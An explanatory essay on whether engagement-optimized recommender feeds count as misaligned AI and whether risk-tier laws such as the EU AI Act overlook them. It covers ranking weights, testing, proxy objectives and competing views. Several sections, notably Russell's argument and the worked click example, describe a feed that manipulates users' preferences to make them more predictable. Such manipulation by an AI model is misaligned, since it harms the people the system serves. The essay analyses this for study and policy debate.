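# Is optimizing feeds for engagement an alignment failure, and do risk-tier AI laws miss it?

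## How a feed is ranked and what calling it misaligned means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos an app plays next. Online shops and film-rental services used such software from around 2000, and social media companies made it central to their products in the 2010s. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which puts first the items the software predicts will draw the most engagement. Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Researchers often compare the result with a reverse-chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

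Some AI researchers regard feeds ranked for engagement as misaligned AI already in wide use, because the software optimizes a stand-in for users' welfare, sometimes at their expense. Others blame the companies' aims, or think that feeds mostly give people what they choose. The answer also matters for risk-tier laws, which sort AI systems into classes of risk, mainly by intended use, and set duties for each class. The European Union's AI Act is one such law, and its heaviest duties short of a ban apply to systems in listed uses or product classes. But a feed's effects may depend less on its use than on what the software optimizes, which is set by a handful of numbers in a ranking formula.

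### From millions of posts to one ordered list

Platforms first apply their moderation rules, removing some items and marking others to be ranked lower. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), a guide from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the same steps in the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. X's filter selects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has liked.

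Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. X's default model in the 2025 code produces 15 such probabilities per post, for actions such as liking, replying and reposting. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), summarises the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity is mostly based on behaviour, so two users are alike if they engaged with the same posts, and two posts are alike if the same users engaged with them. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person and post. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended items,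 and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100. Narayanan thinks the software is powerful in the aggregate, because it can find what will be popular with many people or with a particular niche.

The probabilities still have to become one number per post. Platforms generally use a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The software sorts the candidates by S. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the p's from setting the w's. Estimating the p's is forecasting, which a model can get right or wrong. Setting the w's is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth, which data about users can't settle.

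The system then adjusts the summed score. X's 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by another 0.75 if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56 percent of its score. Other rules limit repeated posts by the same author, and the last step inserts the advertisements.

### How the weights change the order

Suppose a platform tracks only clicks and shares, and has three posts it could show a user. The numbers are invented. A click always counts as 1 point, and the last two columns give each post's score when a share counts as 1 point and when it counts as 10.

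| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a share | Score, share counts 1 | Score, share counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Angry post about a local election | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The gossip ranks first and the election post last with the lower share weight, and the order reverses with the higher one. The two posts tie at a share weight of 4, where 0.30 + 4 × 0.01 and 0.10 + 4 × 0.06 both equal 0.34. The posts, the user, the predictions and the system's purpose are the same in both columns.

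Real weights vary at least this much. X's 2023 release gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and the weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that, in the later release, copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like. The ratio is right (20 to 0.5) but easy to misread. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned analysis of the code, points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Rare actions therefore need large weights to matter. If a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link adds 0.02.

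X also keeps changing the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, lists five successive weights for a predicted tap on "not interested", from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Bekavac and Mayer stress that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Their audit covered the older release, in which all 30 ranking weights were set to zero and the working values were missing, so outsiders could see from it which reactions X predicts but not which it rewards.

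Facebook's history shows how much a single weight in a ranking formula can matter. In 2018 the company began scoring posts by "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. In the formula, which Narayanan reconstructs from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. By 2019 Facebook had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. But the weight on comments stayed high, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. Narayanan therefore suspects that the 2020 change also backfired, though he says nobody outside the company can know this without more documents.

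What a feed optimizes depends on the form of its ranking formula as well as the weights in it. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker as a simulation, fitted it to posts from the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 sets of weights. Roughly three-quarters of them did worse than the original at holding back posts that link to low-credibility sites. A different formula, which shrank a post's whole score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, did much better. The size of that gain deserves some caution because it comes from a simulation and Li and Gao designed the formula, but the point about weighted sums holds regardless.

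### Tests, and what they can measure

Companies choose weights and formulas largely through randomized tests. They show the changed feed to a random group of users, keep a control group on the old one, and compare what the two groups do. YouTube engineers wrote in 2016 that they constantly tuned their ranking objective using live tests. Such tests can detect very small effects. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way of finding candidate videos on TikTok. In live tests, it raised engagement with the targeted category of content by about 4.1 percent and overall engagement by 0.0111 percent, and even the second increase was statistically significant.

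Slow effects are harder to detect with these tests. Narayanan describes a year-long Facebook test in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but had lowered it by the end. Few tests run for a year, because engineers make many other changes in the meantime. The tests cannot detect harm to society at large. If a feed damages a country's elections, the control group lives in that country too, so comparing the groups won't reveal the damage.

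### Why engagement

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a good reputation, but none of these goals determines which of 500 posts its software should put first. The software can rank posts by engagement because users either react to each item shown or don't. Engagement data is also plentiful. YouTube's engineers trained on watches rather than thumbs-up or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Engagement is also linked to revenue, since people who engage tend to come back and see more advertisements.

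Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement* for the Integrity Institute, argues that executives treat engagement as a means to long-run retention, usually measured by how many people open the app each day, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more retention. His best example is YouTube, which switched from ranking for clicks to ranking for watch time in 2012. Clicks fell in the short run, but retention rose in the long run. He reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1 to 9 percent higher long-term daily use than users with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10 percent more time. Published results from Meta's 2020 experiments support the claim about time. Switching people to a chronological feed for three months cut their time on Facebook by 20 percent and on Instagram by 10 percent. Neither of the Facebook experiments he describes included figures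 for daily use, so that part of the claim relies on his knowledge of the industry.

If retention is the goal, ranking by engagement alone is a mistake even from the company's side. Cunningham's argument is that engagement measures immediate appeal, and that clickbait, scams and false headlines have plenty of it. Shops that sold apples only by their looks would end up with handsome, bland apples. He puts this in a small model. Let e be a post's predicted engagement, q its quality and r its effect on retention, all on a common scale and normally distributed. Write ρₑ and ρ_q for the correlations of e and q with r, and γ for the correlation between e and q. The best estimate of r is then

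[(ρₑ − γρ_q)e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)q] / (1 − γ²)

When γ is negative, meaning that engaging posts tend to be poor ones, quality gets extra weight. For example, if ρₑ = 0.5, ρ_q = 0.2 and γ = −0.3 (again invented numbers), engagement gets a weight of about 0.62 and quality about 0.38. With γ = 0, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.2.

Platforms do act on this. Facebook, for instance, demotes links to pages full of advertisements, and most ranking formulas include hundreds of such adjustments. An essay in Lawfare, several of whose authors work on Instagram's policies, objects that focusing on engagement alone misdescribes systems that also use survey answers, freshness and relevance. That is a fair description of the code, but it does not quite answer Cunningham's point that predicted engagement remains the core of the score and that the company judges most of the additions by whether people keep coming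 back.

### What "misaligned" would mean here

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want. For the company, engagement is a proxy for retention and revenue. If the defenders of feeds are right, it is also a proxy for users getting something worthwhile. An alignment failure occurs when a system competently pursues an objective that departs from what the people it should serve want or need. A feed that shows random posts because of a bug has failed, but this is not an alignment failure because the feed is not pursuing an objective competently.

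The definition doesn't specify whom the system should serve, and people disagree about that. Engagement can fail as a proxy for retention or for users' welfare. When clickbait draws clicks but drives users away, engagement no longer tracks retention, and the company has every reason to fix the problem. When people return daily to something that does them no good, retention no longer tracks welfare. The feed may then suit the company perfectly while failing its users, and there is no commercial pressure to change it. Cunningham finds that hyper-partisan or abusive material often fits this second case, because ranking it lower tends to reduce retention.

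Whether such a feed fails its users depends on how we judge what they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour is taken to show they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing there had been fewer chips. Asking people what they want can also mislead. Cunningham notes that users often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time.

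People arguing about feeds often conflate three questions: whether the proxy departs from users' welfare, whether the system changes its users, and whether anyone intended either. Answering one doesn't settle the others. YouTube's old click-based ranking filled the site with sexualized thumbnails, which was plainly not what viewers wanted, and it could have done so without changing anyone's tastes. A music service might teach a listener to love jazz, which changes the listener but does no harm. Researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case in which a learning system's outputs alter its own future inputs, whether or not the change is harmful.

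A feed can promote content that most people dislike without anyone planning it. Narayanan's example is online advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software counts the advertisement as a success, and it has no record of everyone else's disgust. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise argue that a company with no bad motive could still go wrong by inferring what users want from their behaviour. But a company can also learn about the problem and choose how to respond. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model that recognized posts "bad for the world", and found that such posts tended to reach more people. The first version of the model successfully suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often. The company then decided to use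 a weaker version, whatever anyone had intended before that test.

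## The view that engagement ranking is misaligned AI already in wide use

Facebook's managers knew what they were giving up when they chose the weaker model. But many researchers who call feeds misaligned think the problem starts earlier, when a company gives a capable system a measurable target that leaves out much of what users care about. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, gives the best-known statement of this view in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

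### Russell's argument about predictable people

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people set a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules state the whole objective. Russell thinks it fails in the wider world because people almost never manage to write down everything they care about, and a capable machine can do great damage to whatever they leave out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls the selection of content on social media "perhaps the clearest example" of why people should shape technology and not the reverse.

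A system that maximizes clicks can learn what each person likes and show them that. In the book, Russell describes another way to get clicks: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. A system that moved its users toward the extremes could therefore collect more clicks, even if nobody at the company wanted to radicalize anyone.

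An invented example shows how a feed could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a political moderate clicks on 5 percent of the posts a feed picks, and a committed partisan clicks on 10 percent. Over 100 posts, catering to the moderate's present tastes gets 5 clicks on average. Now suppose the moderate clicks on only 2 percent of partisan posts, but seeing 20 of them is enough to turn that person into a partisan. The feed then averages 0.4 clicks on those 20 posts instead of 1, but 8 on the remaining 80, for a total of 8.4.

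Only a system that counts later clicks as well as the next one makes this gain, since each of the 20 posts does worse than the post it replaced. Whether companies train feeds that way is an engineering question. The argument also assumes that people are fairly easy to change, and Russell offers little evidence for this. In the book he blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In the later paper he writes only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism in many countries". The paper's source for the claim that feeds learn to manipulate people is a 2019 *Wired* article he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg.

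Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want, learn about it from people's behaviour, and defer to them in the meantime. He doesn't think a better metric would solve the problem. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he admits that his own approach also has difficulties. Behaviour can mislead a machine about what people want. If it watched someone lose at chess and took every move to be rational, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change with experience, so a machine built to satisfy them could make its task easier by gradually changing them. Replacing clicks with preferences as the target therefore wouldn't by itself remove the reward for changing people.

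### The wider case

Russell's argument is one part of a broader case for calling feeds misaligned, which has four premises:

1. Engagement is a proxy, and it departs from what users want or need.
2. Companies optimize this proxy very strongly, which makes the departure larger.
3. A feed influences what its users do, and the system then learns from what they did.
4. Feeds fill so many hours of so many lives that even a small loss per hour adds up.

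If all four premises hold, feeds meet the definition of an alignment failure, provided that they ought to serve their users, which is a value judgment. The premises are mostly factual, although the first also depends on whether we go by what people do, what they say, or what they would choose on reflection. Part of the third is easy to accept, because people can only click on what they see. The dispute is over whether the feed's influence lasts and changes what they like.

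In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for people deciding which of the world's problems to work on, Vendrov and Nixon state the first two premises bluntly. They write that thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power are devoted to optimizing metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about", though they do not measure that correlation.

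Vendrov and Nixon cite about a billion hours a day spent on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion on YouTube in 2019. They estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on all such services, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better-aligned feeds would make that time 1 percent better, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life to today's feeds each year. The hours come from the companies' figures, but the 1 percent is an assumption, and Vendrov and Nixon could easily imagine the true loss being 100 times larger or smaller. In 2021 they added a note calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". The fourth premise is therefore much better supported on time spent than on harm.

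They define an aligned feed as one that serves what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. For example, a service could send people a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between politics, sports and education, ask how they would like to divide it, and adjust the feed to match. They also see a danger in only partly aligning a feed, since one that filtered out anger would also filter out justified anger, such as anger at a genocide.

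Vendrov and Nixon think companies haven't built aligned feeds because the research is hard and its benefits would spread to competitors. They expect the industry to adopt aligned feeds once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable, and they call this outcome inevitable if their account is roughly right. Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model counts against this, since the company already had a tool that worked. Vendrov and Nixon also favored working on feeds because they hoped researchers could try out ideas on systems with billions of users, learn quickly which ones worked, and apply them to far more capable AI later.

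Stray, Halevy and colleagues, a group that includes employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, make a more cautious case in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). They define engagement as behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else, so there is no reason to expect it to match exactly what users value. For example, if older people read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time (how long a person spends on an item) as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

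Optimization can widen such gaps. Stray and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people use it to make important decisions. For instance, when schools use test scores to decide who advances, teachers begin to teach to the test. It is hard to find something better to optimize. A rule against promoting falsehoods doesn't determine which true stories a news feed should show. Some companies train models to predict how each user would answer a survey question about a post, so that a small number of real answers can inform predictions for all users. Stray and colleagues consider this promising, but point out that the predictions are also proxies, so companies must keep checking them against real answers.

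They are also less sure than Russell that feeds have done serious damage. They found conflicting evidence on both well-being and polarization, and most of the well-being studies could not separate the effects of ranking from those of social media in general. Someone can accept their account of proxies and still doubt that the harm is large.

### A well-meaning platform that still goes wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only their behaviour. They deliberately leave out greed, the obvious explanation for a gap between engagement and welfare.

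Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and scrolls through items one at a time. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as that side remains interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with snacks that are hard to stop eating.
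- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective side is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W on each. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The expected length of a visit, T, and the expected welfare from it, S, are therefore

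T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side decides whether to visit, and stays away if S would be negative. The platform never sees S, but it does see T, which Kleinberg and colleagues use to measure engagement.

Take W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit is worth 4 if nothing appeals to the user's impulsive side. Now suppose the platform tries increasingly moreish content and changes nothing else.

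| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit (T) | Welfare per visit (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.75, engagement increases from 2 to 5 while welfare falls from 4 to 1. A platform maximizing engagement would settle at p = 0.8, where visits are worth nothing to the user. Any further increase would make the user quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

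The platform can't tell this apart from success by visit length. If it had instead found content with no moreishness that kept the reflective side interested for longer, with q = 0.8, visits would also have lasted five items, but each would have been worth 10 to the user, compared with 1 in the table.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since an item that is hard to resist may also be worth more. If v = 3 + p, with the other values as before, welfare rises along with engagement until p reaches about 0.29, then starts to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best possible result when nothing is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. When engagement and welfare conflict, the most engaging content either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of instructional videos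 does when one short video would have been enough.

The platform's only mistake is to infer what users want from what they do. A non-profit owner could make the same mistake, as could a public-spirited outsider whose browser plugin re-ranked the feed using only engagement data. A well-meaning platform could check the inference by surveying users about their visits, or by inserting reminders to take a break and seeing how many people leave immediately. A company that can run such checks and doesn't has a weaker excuse for the mistake.

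The model shows what can happen, but Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p or q for any real feed. They also count only the reflective side's interests as the user's real ones, and anyone who thinks an evening of mindless videos is a good way to spend time will object to that. The model may understate the harm from feeds in one respect, because its users foresee how long they will be stuck and never make a visit that they expect to leave them worse off, while real people may misjudge this. The users' tastes also stay fixed, so the model supports the first two premises without relying on Russell's claim that feeds change people.

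It also casts doubt on retention as a remedy. Cunningham argued that companies care more about retention than engagement, but the user in the table keeps coming back as the value of each visit falls from 4 to 1. In a large population, people with better things to do would quit sooner, so a drop in visitors would give some warning. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly objects that most recommender systems that supposedly optimize for long-term value still measure it by retention or sustained engagement. The paper is mainly about generative AI, such as chatbots, and warns against judging those systems by continued use alone.

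### Why prediction might favour impulse

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that maximizes engagement could end up with either valuable or merely moreish content, depending on what is available. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect the moreish kind. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about people's impulses.

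Lerman calls the result "functional misalignment", a systematic mismatch between the behaviour a system predicts and the human goals those predictions should serve. The system works as designed, so there is no malfunction to repair.

Feedback then makes the mismatch worse. People's clicks become training data, which determines what they see next, and small early differences grow. Lerman's clearest example is MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which participants judged songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between identically set up groups. A song's quality, measured in a control group, was a poor guide to its popularity. The site's rankings involved no personalization or planning, so feedback can distort what a system promotes without the foresight that Russell's argument requires. However, MusicLab didn't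 test whether anyone was worse off as a result.

Lerman extends the argument from individual users to whole societies. If anger at political opponents reliably draws reactions, feeds will spread it, users will learn to post more of it, and even people who never open the app will be affected. Lerman suggests that a similar loop contributes to eating disorders. In this loop, pictures of idealized bodies provoke envy, which increases engagement, so feeds show vulnerable teenagers more of them.

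The paper also rejects some popular remedies. Collecting more data about impulsive behaviour doesn't reveal what people want on reflection, and predicting that behaviour more accurately may make things worse. Lerman thinks disclosure doesn't help much either, because "a fully transparent engagement-maximizing algorithm remains a misaligned one."

Lerman proposes a framework for research and reports no new data. Much of the argument depends on the claim that impulses are easier to predict, which Lerman supports with a study of how people evaluate answers on the website Stack Exchange. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. Lerman concludes that companies can't protect things like diversity of opinion by adding them to an engagement formula, and that society needs limits on optimization itself. That may be too pessimistic, because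 Lerman also cites large field experiments in which alternative rankings modestly reduced polarization without much loss of engagement.

### Why laws that sort AI by use might miss this

If these researchers are right, the danger comes from a feed's objective, which a regulator who classifies systems by use has no particular reason to examine. Facebook's feed, for example, had the same use before and after the company cut the weight on reshares.

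The harm may also lack an identifiable victim or a single unlawful act. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules focus on harm to identifiable individuals and so largely overlook the combined effect of "many individually lawful platform design and optimisation decisions".

A ban on manipulation might not reach feeds either. An early draft of the EU's AI Act would have prohibited techniques that work below the level of consciousness or exploit vulnerable groups, if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit focused on AI risks, noted that the draft left other manipulation of adults to existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's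 AI policy website, objects that a feed can change people's preferences through many small, visible influences. It proposes that the law also recognize harm to people's time and autonomy. Both criticisms are of the draft, not the final law.

Some people who hold this view would regulate effects directly. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) summarizes a *Wired* article that Russell later cited. The article proposes a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The body would organize trials of algorithms that can modify people's preferences before companies release them to billions of users. Kommerskollegium also compares such systems to drugs, food additives and financial products, whose makers must assess risks in advance, but it does not propose a new law.

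Legislators could instead add feeds to the list of high-risk uses. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, reports that Green lawmakers in the European Parliament proposed this for the largest platforms, but that the amendment failed. Nannini, in *From Categorical to Contextual*, doubts that simply dividing systems into high-risk and other can deal with the varied ways algorithms influence people. Even the Greens' amendment would have put a large platform's feed in the same class however much weight it gave to reshares, so any difference would have had to come from the duties attached to that class.

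## Two views that reject the alignment diagnosis

Facebook's own staff set the weight on reshares, so some critics blame the company's aims rather than its software. They argue that a feed works if it does what its owner asks. Other critics doubt that there is much fault to explain, because people choose what they click on and can close the app. Both groups reject misaligned AI as the diagnosis, but they would want very different laws.

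### Doing what the owner wants

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) define two terms that can be used to blame the owner. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They complain that much writing on AI, including Russell's, is about aligning machines with "our" goals without making clear who "we" are.

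In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network. In one, Mark learns that the system has sharply increased political polarization and carries on. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved its goal at society's expense. In the other, the same discovery dismays him, and the failure is one of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow to cover everything he cared about. The software, users and polarization could be identical in both examples. An inspector could learn from the code and data what the system optimizes, but not whether its owner minds the results.

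Korinek and Balwit trace most social failures to externalities, effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them. Polarization that reaches people who never open the app is a clear example. Harm to users is a less clear example because they opened the app, though Korinek and Balwit do count manipulating customers under false pretences as an externality.

Society must also have a view before a system can violate it. No voting method reliably turns many people's preferences into one complete and consistent ranking, so Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against choices on which people generally agree. A feed that helped start deadly riots would count as misaligned, but one that showed people more reality television than documentaries probably wouldn't. Many complaints about feeds fall between these two cases.

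Korinek applied a version of the distinction to Facebook in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (2021), relying on press reports of the documents that Haugen leaked. Korinek thinks most of the problems they described were social failures, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have put engagement ahead of the common good. But Korinek counts the misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines as a failure of direct control, because Facebook became a rampant source of it even though Zuckerberg had launched a campaign to promote the vaccines in March 2021.

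### When the feed disappointed the company

Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" seems to be another case, like the vaccine campaign, in which a feed did not do what its owner wanted. Facebook said it would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), by Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, gave examples that included a friend seeking advice and a friend asking for travel recommendations. Facebook would continue to demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* reported that Zuckerberg expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

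According to Korinek, the change promoted outrage instead. If the announcement stated the company's real aim, this was a failure of direct alignment, and it is easy to explain. The formula treats a high predicted chance of a comment the same way whether the post is a question about a trip or the start of a quarrel. But an announcement is weak evidence of a company's aims, since no company would announce that it wanted quarrels.

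Facebook's later conduct looks more like a social failure. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the company didn't cut the reshare weight until 2020, despite what it had learned about viral posts, and kept giving political posts some credit for predicted comments or shares until 2021. Facebook may have been dismayed at first by what its feed promoted, but for a year or two it behaved more like a company that knew and carried on.

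Notifications provide a cleaner test because the company's interest is easier to identify. Narayanan describes a year-long Facebook test in which extra notifications produced an early gain that had turned into a loss by the end. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also discusses this test.

Instagram had a similar experience. It had used a model that predicted whether people would click on a notification, but someone likely to click may be about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a new model that picked out the notifications most likely to change what people did. Using it, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a further cut in volume and a higher click-through rate, the share of notifications that people click.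 The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that people clicked more often, because dropping the notifications they ignore also raises it.

Feeds themselves have produced the same pattern. Facebook switched off some of its quality adjustments for a random group of users. The adjustments that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but rose above a comparison group's within three months.

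Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from large platforms, said such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision 95 percent of the time. The experts also suspected that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories. However, they named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more likely, and content quality is central to the argument about feeds.

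Creators can also frustrate a company's aims. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for attention on a platform that ranks by engagement. A creator who wants reposts can make better posts or write something offensive that people will repost with a comment. Even a platform that wanted only engagement might therefore get more of it by ranking on something else.

It also isn't always clear what "the company wants" means. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective. Executives track daily users and revenue, teams work toward goals over 6 to 12 months, engineers approve changes after tests of a week or two, and the ranking formula predicts single actions. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for choosing the formula's weights to keep the most users in the long run. A feed can follow its formula exactly and still fall short of the executives'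 goals.

These cases refute the claim that feeds simply do what their owners want, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that owners are to blame. In the tests of notifications and clickbait, the company eventually saw the problem in its own numbers, which gave it a reason to act. But when Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model, a better proxy would not have helped unless the company had also been willing to accept fewer visits.

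If the owner's aims are at fault, the law has to change what owners may do or what they gain from it. Korinek and Balwit list bans, minimum standards, lawsuits by people who were harmed, and impact assessments like those for new highways. They prefer taxes where an activity is harmful only in excess. They also think society should increasingly impose rules directly on AI systems, not only on the companies that run them. Such rules could restrain an owner with bad aims and also help a well-meaning one who can't control the system, so a regulator wouldn't need to know which kind of owner it was dealing with.

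In the Brookings essay, Korinek proposes an American agency, the AI Control Council, that could select systems for oversight by their size, computing power or reach. The council could run its own experiments and require a social network to report on its users' mental health and on democratic debate. Selecting by reach would cover a very large feed even if a list of risky uses omitted it.

### The view that people get what they choose

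An engineer who works on Netflix's recommendations raised a more basic objection. Vendrov and Nixon ask in their essay why recommender systems aren't already aligned, and the engineer replied that he or she didn't know what the question meant. People would certainly rather have suggestions from Netflix or YouTube than random ones, the engineer argued, so in that sense the systems are already aligned. The engineer added that if "aligned" means something more, somebody needs to explain how to measure it, or nobody will know whether research is making progress.

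The engineer doubted that asking users would help. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. Few Netflix customers rate anything, and settings for customizing recommendations often fail because people don't use them. If Netflix followed stated preferences and more customers cancelled, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched. If people pay for what they want, the company has a strong incentive to provide it.

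Random suggestions are a weak baseline. Another participant in the exchange had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which led to more viewing than that person wanted, and suggested asking whether users are better off with a recommender than without one, which an experiment could test. The point about subscriptions is a good one for Netflix, because paying a monthly bill is more deliberate than letting the next episode play. It doesn't apply to Facebook or TikTok, which earn their money from advertisers. Even Netflix subscribers pay for the whole catalogue, so their subscriptions are weak evidence of whether they like the order in which it appears.

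The engineer is right that measurement is hard. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. One platform reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. But a weak measure of users' satisfaction gives no more reason to think a feed serves them well than badly.

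Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to the quality of the evidence. He had read the most popular arguments for worrying about recommender systems and found them unconvincing. He accepted Vendrov and Nixon's point about scale but distrusted their sources, and he noted that many of the problems they describe seem to predate recommender systems. He was also unimpressed that companies had changed their products after public campaigns, since enough public anger would make a company do that whether or not the harm was real.

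Shah also questioned the comparison with AI alignment. In his view, the main worry about AI is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. His point matters less under a broader definition that only requires a system to be good at pursuing the wrong objective. It is more relevant to Russell's claim that feeds learn to change people, because a system that gives up clicks today to gain more later is doing something close to planning.

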